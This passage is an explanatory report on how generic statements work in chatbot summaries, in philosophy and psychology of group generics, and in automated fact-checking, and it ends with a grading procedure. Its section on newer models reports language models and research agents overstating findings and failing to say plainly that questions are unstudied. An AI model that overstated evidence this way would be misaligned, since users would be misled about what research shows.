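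Some of these changes matter much more than others. One abstract reported that among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated with" less cancer than no surgery. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated with", but still specified the patients and the comparison, and attributed the conclusion to the study. Another abstract concluded that an operation for severely poor circulation was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully. DeepSeek called the operation "safe and effective". Both summaries receive the same code, although only the second makes a new claim about what the treatment achieves.

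The study also uses the source text as its baseline, without assessing whether the source's claims were justified. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that this measures how closely a summary follows the text, not whether it distorts the evidence. He points out that abstracts are short and cautious, while authors use the discussion section to say what their results might mean. Readers expect a summary to do some of that interpreting too.

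Abstracts are sometimes less cautious than the rest of the article, however. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A summary could therefore match the abstract and still overstate the findings. The ratings came from a single model, but they are a good reason to check a summary against the full article.

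### Newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on models from late 2025 or 2026. Such delays are common. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, found that papers from early 2026 still tested GPT-4o and GPT-4 most often. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the widening did not reliably appear, but he used only one article and calls the test anecdotal.

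The closest test on newer models covers a harder task, writing long reports from many documents. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) extracted the main conclusions from each report. One AI agent then searched the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another for evidence against it or limiting it. A judge model compared each conclusion with all this evidence and scored it for overstatement from 1 (none) to 5. These are the results for one of the four sets of questions.

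| System | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The percentages are rough, because a human annotator scored only 62% of the conclusions that the judge rated 3 or more that high. Still, the Claude models overstated more than the GPT models here, so the advice to use Claude for summaries may be out of date.

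Part of the problem was that the systems rarely opened the documents they cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of them and Luna opened 19%, and they relied on search results for the rest. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 61% to 25% for Sonnet and from 29% to 12% for Luna. The instructions alone helped Sonnet somewhat and Luna only slightly. So asking for care doesn't always backfire, but it works much better if the model has the full document.

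Newer models can also overstate results they are able to assess correctly. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. The models also overstated what related papers had established, but they identified most of these overstatements when separately asked to check the papers' full texts.

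### How readers understand scientific generics

Whether a widened claim misleads readers depends on how they interpret it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) presented 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 experts. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "the study suggests that". Participants used five-point scales to rate how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The researchers also put the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

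The table shows how much higher or lower each group rated the generics than laypeople did.

| Group | Number | Generalizability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 136 | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | 65 | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Other scientists | 20 | −0.23 | −0.12 |
| Other experts | 19 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 50 runs | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50 runs | 0.53 | 0.69 |

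The differences for other scientists and other experts were not statistically significant, and those groups were small. Of the 192 laypeople, 179 had a bachelor's degree. People with less education might differ more from the researchers.

The models' high ratings are not necessarily mistakes. Evidence from many studies supports the claim about statins, and DeepSeek often cited such background knowledge to explain its ratings. Peters and colleagues also acknowledge that their scale doesn't separate how broad a claim sounds from how broadly the rater thinks it is true. The gap in credibility ratings is harder to explain in these ways, because ChatGPT-5 rated the generics a point higher than laypeople did, while the researchers best placed to judge them gave lower ratings.

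Putting a conclusion in the past tense lowered its generalizability rating by an average of 0.36 points, and hedging lowered it by 0.30. But the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's. Peters and colleagues conclude that it may do little to stop laypeople from overgeneralizing. This weakens an earlier recommendation by Peters and Chin-Yee that developers make chatbots summarize results in the past tense. It also gives graders another reason not to treat a change of tense as serious by itself.

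The people and models also chose the best wording for a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the people who answered, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% preferred the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its runs, sometimes with the explanation that it was easier for non-experts to use. DeepSeek had rated generics as more widely applicable than any other group did but chose the generic in only 4% of its runs, so a model's ratings don't reliably predict which wording it will prefer.

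### The case for generics in science

Scientists often write generics. In a 2019 study cited in Lemeire's *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, DeJesus and colleagues found at least one generic in the title, highlights or abstract of 89% of the psychology articles they sampled. Lemeire argues that using generics is often good scientific practice. On his theory, a scientific generic attributes a property to a kind, and that property helps make the kind a useful category for research in the scientist's field.

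Researchers can use a generic to state a finding while leaving open what they don't yet know. "Sound waves carry gravitational mass" lets physicists agree on a surprising result before they have worked out the conditions in which it holds. Generics also let researchers describe how properties are related without counting the members of a category, express complex claims briefly and signal which categories matter in their field.

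Adding a quantifier can make a scientific claim less accurate. "Americans overestimate social class mobility" compared the average American estimate with the actual level. The researchers didn't examine how likely any individual American was to overestimate it, so a grader who changed the sentence to "most Americans overestimate social class mobility" would be adding a claim that the study didn't test. Similarly, "the drug improves survival" can be true of the average even if most patients live no longer.

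Lemeire's defense is strongest when experts write for other experts in the same field. He accepts that a newcomer may read the title about Americans as a claim about most of them. He also warns that generics about "people" can hide how narrow a sample was, citing a study in which 94% of the psychology papers examined had sampled only Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations. People who read a chatbot's summary often lack the experts' background knowledge, so a generic isn't suitable for them just because scientists use it among themselves.

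### Checking one summary

The evidence above suggests the following routine for a grader who has both the summary and the article.

1. Mark each claim about results in the summary, and find the passage in the article that supports it. Read the results and limitations as well as the abstract.
2. List the limits on the article's claim: who took part, what treatment they had, what the researchers compared it with, which outcome they measured, how long the study lasted and how large the effect was. Note which of these are missing from the summary.
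3. Decide whether each missing limit could change what the intended reader believes or does. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, uses different criteria for different readers. For doctors these include the dose and which patients the trial selected, and for patients they include how the risks compare with the benefits.
4. Look for anything new in the summary, such as a recommendation or greater certainty. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has useful questions for this, such as whether the summary drops words like "may" and "suggests" or presents a hypothesis as an established fact. Words such as "guaranteed" and "completely" also deserve attention, since *RIGOURATE* (2026) found that language of this sort became more common as scientific claims became more overstated.
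5. Give the article and the summary to a model in a new conversation, and ask about one claim at a time. Zyskind's results suggest that a model will catch many overstatements this way, including its own.
6. Judge separately whether the evidence supports the article's claim. Models are still weak at drawing conclusions from health studies. In the September 2026 results of *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), the best of seven recent models had a factual F1 score of only 0.411 out of 1.

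In one summary that Peters and Chin-Yee collected, for example, LLaMA 3.3 described dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes.

| Detail | Article's conclusion | Summary | Does the change matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without certain other drugs | Young people with type 2 diabetes | Probably not |
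| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Missing | Yes, for a doctor |
| Comparison | Placebo | Missing | Yes, if the reader is choosing between drugs |
| Duration | 26 weeks | Missing | Yes, because people usually need treatment for years |
| Body mass index | No effect | Missing | Yes, for someone hoping to lose weight |
| Safety | Not mentioned | "Safe" | Yes |

A grader should mark the claim about effectiveness as widened, mainly because it leaves out the comparison and the 26-week limit. The grader should check the claim about safety separately, against the side effects reported in the full article. Changing "is" to "was" would not fix either problem.

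## Judging generics about social groups

A generic about a group of people can mislead even when the facts support it. Suppose that most women in some society defer to men at work and at home. "Women are submissive" would be true in that society by the standard that makes "cars have radios" true. Haslanger (2010) argues in *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground* that we should deny the claim anyway.

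Haslanger's reason concerns what listeners infer from the sentence, not what it literally means. She thinks that when a speaker says "women are submissive" instead of "most women are submissive", listeners will normally infer that women are submissive because of what it is to be a woman. That is false in the imagined society, where women defer because of social arrangements, such as who owns property and how parents raise girls.

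An implicature is something that a speaker conveys without stating it. If a letter recommending a philosophy student praises only his handwriting, the reader will conclude that he isn't much of a philosopher. Unless someone objects, an implicature becomes part of the common ground, which is what the people in a conversation take for granted. Haslanger worries that ideas about women's nature spread this way without anyone having to defend them. People who hold these ideas then treat women as naturally submissive, which helps keep women in submissive roles.

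She illustrates the implicature with "women have noses". The sentence is true, but it invites the reply "well, humans have noses". That reply makes sense if the listener took the speaker to mean that being a woman has something to do with having a nose.

### Denying a sentence that may be true

Haslanger recommends denying sentences like "women are submissive" by using what linguists call metalinguistic negation, which can reject what a phrase suggests even when the phrase is literally accurate. For example, someone who says "he's not meeting a woman, he's meeting his wife!" knows that the wife is a woman, but rejects what "a woman" would suggest. Haslanger would deny "women are submissive" even if every woman were submissive, because submission is not part of women's nature.

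This may work well in conversation, but it would make a grader's records hard to use, because the verdict "false" would cover both sentences with wrong facts and sentences with correct facts and a false implicature. A reader could also wrongly take the denial "women are not submissive" to mean that women in that society mostly don't defer to men. It is clearer to record separate judgments about the facts and about what a reader is likely to infer.

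Haslanger also describes how a speaker, when challenged, might say he meant only that most women are submissive, then go back to saying "women are submissive", which brings back the implicature. A chatbot's answer can make the same shift if it starts with a survey result and ends with a sentence about what women are like.

Feminists use generics too, and "women are oppressed" is an obvious problem for the argument. If generics convey that a trait lies in a group's nature, this one conveys that women are oppressed by nature. Haslanger offers two replies:

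- The context cancels the implicature, because people who say that women are oppressed are usually criticizing the oppression.
- The implicature is true but harmless. Bachelors are unmarried because of what it is to be a bachelor, yet no man is a bachelor by nature. If being a woman is partly a social position, women could be oppressed because they are women without any individual being oppressed by nature.

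Haslanger isn't convinced that the second reply is acceptable. The first is more plausible, but it limits her argument about "women are submissive". If that sentence appeared in a chapter on unjust marriage laws, the context could cancel its implicature too. A grader therefore has to read the surrounding text before deciding that a sentence misleads.

### Experiments on essentialism

Psychologists have tested whether generics lead people to essentialize groups, that is, to believe that a group's members share an inner nature that causes their traits. In *Effects of Generic Language on Category Content and Structure*, Gelman, Ware and Kleinberg (2010) taught four-year-olds and adults facts about an invented kind of animal, the zarpie. In three experiments, some participants heard generics such as "zarpies hate ice cream", while others heard about individuals, as in "this zarpie hates ice cream".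 Those who heard generics were more likely to essentialize zarpies.

In 2012, Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek extended the result to people. They invented a group whose members differed in race, ethnicity, gender and age, so nothing visible united them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both preschoolers and adults came to essentialize the group after hearing generics about it. In another experiment, the researchers led parents to essentialize the group, and these parents then used more generics when they talked about it with their children. Generics could therefore help pass essentialist beliefs from parents to children.

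The philosopher Jennifer Saul lists several ways in which such studies measure essentialism. Researchers check whether participants:

- explain a property by the group's nature or by a stable trait
- expect a stranger with the property to belong to the group
- expect members to share other properties too
- think the property is innate or inevitable

Members of a religion share many practices because they learn them from one another. Someone who knows this would give the same answers on the second and third measures, even without believing in an inner nature.

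Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, tested whether generics convey that a group has an inner nature or only that a pattern is not accidental. They told 240 American children aged four to nine about an invented social group, using generics about either biological or cultural properties. The generics always led children to think that the properties were not accidental. But the four- and five-year-olds attributed the pattern to socialization (how the group brings people up), while the older children inferred either an inner nature or socialization, depending on the type of property. Noyes and Keil had reported in 2019 that generics made adults more essentialist only when the properties were biological.

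Rhodes and colleagues (2025) defend the link between generics and essentialism in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*. They argue that the effects of a generic sometimes don't depend on its content, so that even "girls are great at math" can lead children to see girls and boys as fundamentally different kinds of people. This conflicts with the results for older children, whose inferences did depend on content. Noyes and Keil tested the effect of content directly, so their study is better evidence on this point, though it covers only one invented group.

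If generics convey only that a pattern is no accident, Haslanger's argument applies to some sentences more than others. Readers may well attribute a claimed difference in mathematical ability or aggression to biology, and one in clothes or festivals to upbringing. They could read "Women are submissive" with either cause in mind, which is another reason to check whether the text gives one.

Generics about groups can also affect what children do. In work by Cimpian, Mu and Erickson that the encyclopedia describes, children did worse at an unfamiliar game after hearing a generic such as "boys are really good at this game". Rhodes, Leslie and their collaborators compared "let's be scientists" with "let's do science". Girls and other children from groups underrepresented in science showed more engagement and persistence after hearing science described as an activity. A chatbot that teaches children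 might therefore do better to describe the activity than to use a generic about scientists, even one that is true and sounds harmless, such as "Scientists explore the world using their senses".

### Whether generics are especially harmful

In *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, Saul (2017) doubts that generics deserve special blame. She points out that most of the experiments compared "zarpies hate ice cream" with "this zarpie hates ice cream". The first sentence attributes the trait to many more zarpies, and learning that many members of a group share an odd trait is some reason to suspect a common cause. "Most zarpies hate ice cream" might have had the same effect, but the experiments didn't test it.

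Another drawback of the comparison sentence is that "this" suggests that the property isn't the norm. A children's book might say "this cat has black spots" but would be unlikely to introduce cats with "this cat has a tail". Participants who heard only about "this zarpie" may have concluded that they were learning about unusual zarpies. The experiments may therefore show that sentences about individuals discourage essentialism, not that generics encourage it.

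Saul later helped run the missing comparison. Hoicka, Saul and colleagues (2021) tested children and adults in *Language Signaling High Proportions and Generics Lead to Generalizing, but Not Essentializing, for Novel Social Kinds*. Generics, "most" and "many" all led people to expect the property in other members of the group, but none made people essentialize the group. This conflicts with the 2012 result and supports Saul's view that words such as "most" can have much the same effect as a generic.

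She also disputes Haslanger's account of the implicature. On the usual definition, a speaker implicates something only if listeners must assume that the speaker believes it in order to make sense of the remark as cooperative. We can make sense of "women are submissive" without assuming that the speaker has any view about natures, though we do have to assume that the speaker thinks being a woman is relevant. "People with tonsils are violent" would be baffling unless tonsils had something to do with violence.

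Sentences that aren't generics can also imply that group membership is relevant. A shopkeeper once told Saul that many Asian men are abusive to women, and that a friend's friend was Asian and abusive to his wife. Both statements may be true, since many men of every ethnicity are abusive. The harm came from mentioning ethnicity. A grader who checks only the generics in a chatbot's answer, or only whether the numbers are right, would pass both statements.

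Changing the noun doesn't solve the problem either. Leslie has suggested replacing labels such as "Muslims" with descriptions such as "people who follow Islam". Saul replies that the description will soon work as a label, and that people can still say "people who follow Islam are terrorists".

### Generics that describe injustice

Saul gives examples of generics that people fighting prejudice have good reason to use, including "women are expected to want children" and "Black people face discrimination". "Boys like pink too" and "girls play football" are useful to tell a child who has heard the opposite. A chatbot that avoided all generics about groups would leave out these useful sentences along with the harmful ones.

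The philosopher Katherine Ritchie goes further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and holds that some racial and gender generics are uniquely suited to describing structural injustice, which comes from how a society works and not just from individual prejudice. "Most Black people face discrimination" says roughly how many do, and could be true even if the incidents were unrelated. The generic "Black people face discrimination" also conveys, correctly, that the pattern is no accident.

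A generic about a social group implies that the pattern it describes is no accident. Whether this implication is informative or misleading depends on whether readers will identify the right cause. In "women are expected to want children", the verb indicates that the cause is other people's expectations. "Women want children" doesn't indicate a cause, so a reader could easily attribute the wish to women's nature.

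Generics about injustice are also easy to dismiss unfairly. Saul describes how people treat a generic as a claim about everyone, then reject it because of a single exception. For example, a man might reason that he can't be racist because racists dislike Black people and he has a Black friend. A grader makes a similar mistake by marking "women are expected to want children" false because one family doesn't expect this.

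Tolerance for exceptions also makes stereotypes hard to refute with counterexamples. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* gives the example "Boys play with trucks". Someone who holds this stereotype can dismiss each boy who doesn't as an exception. Asking what evidence the speaker has for the generic is more useful than listing more exceptions.

### When a few violent cases stand for a group

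After a terrorist attack by a Muslim, some people accept "Muslims are terrorists" as readily as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus". A grader needs a standard that rejects the first sentence and accepts the second, but some standards that correctly accept the second also accept the first.

Suppose a country has 1 million Borvians, an invented people, and 9 million others. Ten Borvians and ten others have carried out terrorist attacks.

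| | Borvians | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Attackers | 10 | 10 |
| Share who are attackers | 0.001% | 0.00011% |

Half of the attackers are Borvian, so Borvians appear often in the news. A Borvian is also nine times as likely as anyone else to be an attacker. "Borvians are terrorists" is therefore true on Cohen's relative reading, which compares a random member of the group with a random member of the alternatives. In Tessler and Goodman's model, the average prevalence across the two groups is about 0.00056%, so endorsement at λ = 1 is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00056) = 0.64. Both accounts favor the sentence even though 999,990 of the million Borvians have attacked nobody.

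Cohen could appeal to his homogeneity constraint, since no Borvian toddler is a terrorist, but the verdict would again depend on which divisions of the group count as salient. Leslie rules the sentence out more directly. She requires that members without a striking property be disposed to have it, and ordinary Muslims are not disposed to be terrorists.

Saul objects that mosquitoes aren't disposed to carry the virus "given half a chance", because they have to be exposed to it first. The objection shows that the condition is hard to state precisely, but the two cases still differ, because exposure can infect an ordinary mosquito of a suitable species, while nothing in ordinary Muslim life turns people into terrorists.

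The condition also suggests why people make the mistake. We rarely know what the members of a group are disposed to do, so on Leslie's account we rely on whether the group seems to share a hidden nature. Saul gives the example of an office chair that exploded and killed someone. Nobody concluded that office chairs explode, because we don't think of chairs as having a hidden nature and we have all sat on many safe ones. Familiarity also explains why people in mostly Muslim countries are not tempted to think that Muslims are terrorists.

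If people generalize this readily from single incidents, avoiding generics will do little to stop them. Leslie herself observes that many English explorers reported specific events responsibly, but readers still formed sweeping beliefs about Africans. Saul concludes that we should question any unnecessary mention of a group, such as when a crime report gives the mugger's race only if he is Black. A chatbot that summarizes the news can repeat this pattern without using any generics.

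Comparison can also make a generic about a group more acceptable. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* reports an experiment with invented groups in which people more readily accepted generics about personality traits that distinguished one group from another than about traits the groups shared. The effect appeared only for the group they had learned about second. If the finding carries over to real groups, a question such as "how do the French and the Germans differ?" will make generics about distinctive traits seem more acceptable than is justified by how common those traits are.

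### Norms stated as facts

Leslie (2015) observes that when "boys don't cry" states a norm, a person can coherently accept it and also believe that boys do cry. Similarly, someone could accept "a woman puts family before career" while believing that every woman puts her career first.

These are normative generics, and not all of them are objectionable. "Friends don't let friends drive drunk" became a slogan because people were letting their friends drive drunk. To identify a normative generic, a grader can ask whether the speaker would still stand by it after learning that most of the group doesn't fit. Adding "real" or "good" also helps, since "real boys don't cry" expresses the same norm more explicitly.

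Some generics can be read as either a description or a norm. Haslanger notes that "women wear lipstick" can report what many women do, but she can also imagine it as a reproach to women like her who don't. Young children may hear a norm where adults hear only a description, according to work by Roberts, Ho and Gelman cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A child could then take a chatbot's statement that "girls wear dresses" as an instruction, even if it was meant only to describe a school photo.

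Once a grader has recognized a norm, the grader should decide whether the chatbot is reporting it or endorsing it. "Many boys grow up hearing that they shouldn't cry" reports the norm, and a grader can check it as a factual claim. If the chatbot tells a boy that boys don't cry, it is endorsing the norm, and the grader should judge the statement as advice.

### Group generics in the output of models

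Counting how often "French" appears near "rude" is a poor measure of stereotyping, because writers also use these words to report or reject the stereotype. *GeniL* (2024), a dataset of more than 50,000 sentences in nine languages, distinguishes sentences that promote a generalization about a group, sentences that only mention that people hold it ("People think the French are rude"), and sentences that contain the group and the trait without generalizing ("my French friends think I'm rude"). Most sentences that combined a group with a stereotyped trait did not generalize.

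The distinction matters for chatbots because people ask them what stereotypes exist, and a good answer has to mention some. But if a chatbot writes only that many people consider a group lazy, the reader may suppose the stereotype is partly true. A grader should check whether the answer gives the reader any reason to doubt the stereotype.

*Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning* (Allaway, Taneja and colleagues, 2023) compared five types of reply to essentialist claims such as "liberals are stupid". People most often preferred replies that extend the claim to other groups, such as "conservatives can also be stupid". One of the replies Saul suggests to "Muslims are terrorists" is similar, saying that a few Muslims are terrorists but so are a few Christians. Such replies show that the trait isn't special to the group, but when the trait is an insult such as "stupid",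 they leave the insult unchallenged and apply it to a second group.

Saul also suggests asking how many terrorists the speaker knows of, among more than a billion Muslims, and whether there is any evidence that being Muslim makes a person more likely to be a terrorist. The last question most directly addresses the implication that religion is the cause, and a chatbot could ask a user this politely.

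There is little evidence about which generics about social groups language models accept. Models were cautious about "engineers are male", but they may be less cautious about unfamiliar groups, given how one instruction-tuned model treated stereotypes about invented peoples. Neither result shows how often chatbots produce such generics in ordinary conversation.

A low acceptance rate wouldn't show that a model handles group generics well, because a model that rejected all of them would also reject true ones such as "Black people face discrimination". Testing what cause the model supplies would be more informative. A tester could state that most Borvians rent their homes and ask why Borvians rent. With no further information, the model should say that it doesn't know or list several possible causes. An answer that attributed renting to Borvians' character would be an unsupported essentialist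 explanation. The tester could then add that the law bars Borvians from owning land and check whether the model uses this fact.

### Three sentences, three verdicts

**"Muslims are terrorists" is false.** Only a tiny fraction of the world's more than one billion Muslims are terrorists, and the rest have no disposition to terrorism. The few who are terrorists don't support the generic, just as one exploding chair doesn't support "office chairs explode". Adding context about a particular attack doesn't make the sentence true, though if someone carried out an attack in the name of Islam, a report of it can properly mention the attacker's religion.

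**"Women in this town leave money matters to their husbands" is true but misleading.** Suppose the chatbot writes this about a town where husbands make the financial decisions in 80% of marriages and the law allows only husbands to sign contracts. The sentence is accurate about most married women there, but a reader who doesn't know about the law could conclude that the women dislike dealing with money or are bad at it. If the previous sentence had explained the law, this one would mislead hardly anyone.

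**"Muslims celebrate Eid" is true and harmless.** Some Muslims don't celebrate it, but the festival is part of Islam, so a reader who infers that people celebrate Eid because they are Muslim is right. Few readers would attribute the celebration to an inborn trait. Someone might wrongly assume that a particular Muslim colleague celebrates Eid, but the colleague can easily correct that.

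## Grading a generic claim and rewriting it

Most automatic fact-checkers for chatbot answers split an answer into separate claims, search for evidence about each one, and label each claim as supported or not. FActScore, an early example from 2023, scored model-written biographies by the share of their claims that Wikipedia supported. Such programs can mishandle a generic claim at any of these steps, by discarding it, changing its meaning or applying the wrong rule to the evidence.

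### What fact-checking programs do to generics

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, introduced Claimify, a program that does only the splitting. A language model (GPT-4o in their tests) takes an answer through three stages:

1. Selection: the model discards sentences with nothing to verify and trims opinions from the rest.
2. Disambiguation: if a sentence has several possible meanings, the model uses the context to choose one. It discards the sentence if readers would be unlikely to agree on the meaning.
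3. Decomposition: the model splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own.

On 396 chatbot answers, Claimify agreed with human annotators 91.8% of the time about whether a sentence contained a factual claim. The original text supported 99.0% of the claims Claimify extracted. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) describes the same policy of resolving an ambiguity from context or abstaining.

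The selection instructions list "broad or generic statements" among the things to discard. Judging by the examples, "generic" here means vague, as in a remark that companies can innovate responsibly by putting ethics first. But a model could easily discard "exercise improves mood" as well. A discarded claim counts neither for nor against the answer, so a chatbot could get a perfect score even if its answer contained a false generic claim.

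Claimify's instructions for disambiguation don't count vagueness or generality as ambiguity, so the model doesn't need to determine how many birds "birds fly" covers. It does check for other ambiguities. One answer had an item headed "small modular nuclear reactors" that began "Nuclear power is a carbon-free source of electricity". Claimify couldn't determine whether the sentence referred to those reactors or to nuclear power in general, so it discarded the sentence. A human grader could have checked both readings.

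Splitting a sentence can change what a generic means. Another answer stated that traditional African drums "are played with bare hands or sticks", and one of the programs in the tests extracted the claim that these drums are played with bare hands. The original sentence covers the talking drum, which people usually play with a stick. A fact-checker who saw only the extracted claim might treat the talking drum as a counterexample. The system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) reduces this risk by telling the model to copy claims exactly and not interpret them. That should keep "birds fly" from becoming "all birds fly", but a later step still has to work out what the generic means.

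Metropolitansky and Larson count missing context as a problem mainly when adding it would change the verdict. This makes sense for names and dates but is too lenient for generics. Suppose an answer fully describes the lung cancer trial discussed earlier, but the program extracts only "the drug improves survival". The trial supports both versions, so the missing details would count as harmless.

The rule for combining evidence can also fail. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a system in which two models propose quotations for or against a claim and another model judges what each quotation establishes. A fixed rule then gives the verdict, which is "refuted" if the accepted quotations only contradict the claim and "conflicting" if there are unresolved quotations on both sides.

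This rule is reasonable for a claim about whether a minister resigned. For "birds fly", it works only if the judging model doesn't classify "penguins can't fly" as contradicting the generic. Otherwise a page about penguins would count as refuting the claim, and adding a page about sparrows would make the evidence "conflicting". Fact-checking programs are especially bad at identifying conflicting evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in a recent competition scored above 0.1 on claims with such evidence.

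Showing the program the whole answer should help it interpret a generic, but it may then treat the answer as evidence. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on claims from chatbot answers to questions in Japanese. One small model, LLM-jp-4, labeled 54% of the claims as supported when given each claim with a relevant passage. That rose to 93% when it was also given the question and the full answer, despite instructions to use the answer only to interpret the claim. The other three small models also did much worse with the added text, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were less affected.

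All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details. A direct answer to a question about a kind is often a generic claim, so a grader should check that answer first instead of relying on an overall score.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found problems in human labels too, in *Verifying the Verifiers*. After removing statements that were unclear on their own, they examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and found that 9.1% were ambiguous and 6.7% had the wrong label. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved one specialized fact-checking model from second place to fifth. About 30% of the ambiguous examples had unclear or open-ended wording, a category that could include generics, though the researchers didn't count generics separately.

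### A grading procedure

The procedure below combines the evidence on how people judge and interpret generics with a proposal by Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*. They call a claim misleading if it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. They suggest finding such claims by asking a language model what readers are likely to infer and then checking those inferences. Nobody has tested the combined procedure.

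1. Identify the reading that fits the context. Decide whether the sentence describes a kind or states a norm, and whether the user wants to know what the kind is like or what to expect from the next member. If two readings remain plausible, grade both.
2. Ask whether competent speakers who know the facts would accept the sentence on that reading. If the kind is unfamiliar, look up the facts and find a familiar sentence of the same type. For example, only male seahorses carry the young, so "seahorses carry their young in a pouch" is like "ducks lay eggs".
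3. List what the intended reader will probably infer about numbers (how many members have the property), individuals (whether a particular member has it) and causes (why they have it).
4. Check each of these inferences against the evidence.
5. Grade truth and misleadingness separately. For truth, the options are true, false, not enough evidence, and unclear if the verdict depends on an unresolved reading. For misleadingness, write down what the reader would get wrong.

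Some fact-checking scales use a single grade for both accuracy and missing context. The scale in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) defines "mostly true" as accurate but in need of clarification, and "half true" as partly accurate but missing important details or context. An editor who sees "half true" can't tell whether to correct an error or add missing information.

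A separate grade for misleadingness is useful because true statements can lead to wrong answers. In *MisleadQA* (2026), six language models read true statements that didn't apply to the question. They then chose the wrong answer the statement suggested on 29% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. One model did so 73% of the time, and the other five averaged about 21%. A patient who misapplies a trial's result makes a similar mistake, although these results are only about models.

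Chan and colleagues suggest scoring a claim by the proportion of its likely inferences that the evidence supports, which gives every inference the same weight. If readers would draw ten inferences from a claim about a drug, and the only false one is that the drug is safe in pregnancy, the claim would score 0.9. It is safer to record the most harmful false inference.

A model can draft the list of inferences, but Chan and colleagues warn that it may invent some or introduce social biases. *RCMN* (2026) found that models can often work out how readers will interpret a message but are much less reliable at identifying how it misleads, especially when it leaves something out. A person should therefore compare the claim with the full source.

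### Five claims, graded and rewritten

The table applies the procedure to five sentences. The drug trial is the invented one from earlier. For the last sentence, suppose that 85% of Borvian households rent their homes, compared with 30% of other households, and that the law bars Borvians from owning homes.

| Question and generic | Truth | What the reader may get wrong | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
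| A child asks what birds are like. "Birds fly." | True | Thinks that penguins fly or aren't birds | Most birds can fly, but some, such as penguins and ostriches, can't. |
| A visitor to New York State asks about health risks. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus." | True | Expects most mosquitoes to be infected | Mosquitoes can give people West Nile virus, but in tests across the state, fewer than 1 in 100 carried it. |
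| Someone learning English asks what books are. "Books are paperbacks." | False | Thinks that a hardback isn't a book | Books have pages bound together inside a soft or hard cover. |
| A patient with early-stage lung cancer asks whether a drug works. "The drug improves survival." | Not enough evidence | Expects the drug to help them | In adults with advanced lung cancer, 62% of those who took the drug with chemotherapy were alive after two years, compared with 54% of those who had chemotherapy alone. The trial didn't include early-stage cancer. |
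| A student asks how Borvians live. "Borvians rent their homes." | True | Thinks that Borvians prefer renting or can't save | Most Borvians rent, because the law bars them from owning homes. |

A little over 60 of the nearly 10,000 living bird species are flightless, so more than 99% of species can fly. "Most birds fly" is therefore accurate, but "99% of birds can fly" would be false precision, since the figure is for species, not individual birds. An adult who knows about penguins doesn't need the rewrite. If the child had asked what makes birds *different* from other animals, "birds fly" would still be true, but "birds have feathers" would be a better answer because bats fly too.

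For the mosquito sentence, a figure helps the visitor judge the risk. The New York survey found the virus in an average of 0.28% of the mosquitoes tested. If ten bites came from ten different mosquitoes picked at random from that population, the chance that at least one was infected would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0028)^10 ≈ 0.028, or about 3%

The chance of catching the virus would be lower still, since a bite from an infected mosquito doesn't always pass it on. "0.28% of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" would be too precise, because the survey covered two species in one state, and only about 65 of the world's roughly 3,600 mosquito species are known carriers. "Some mosquitoes carry the virus" is accurate, but the visitor wouldn't learn from it how rare infection is.

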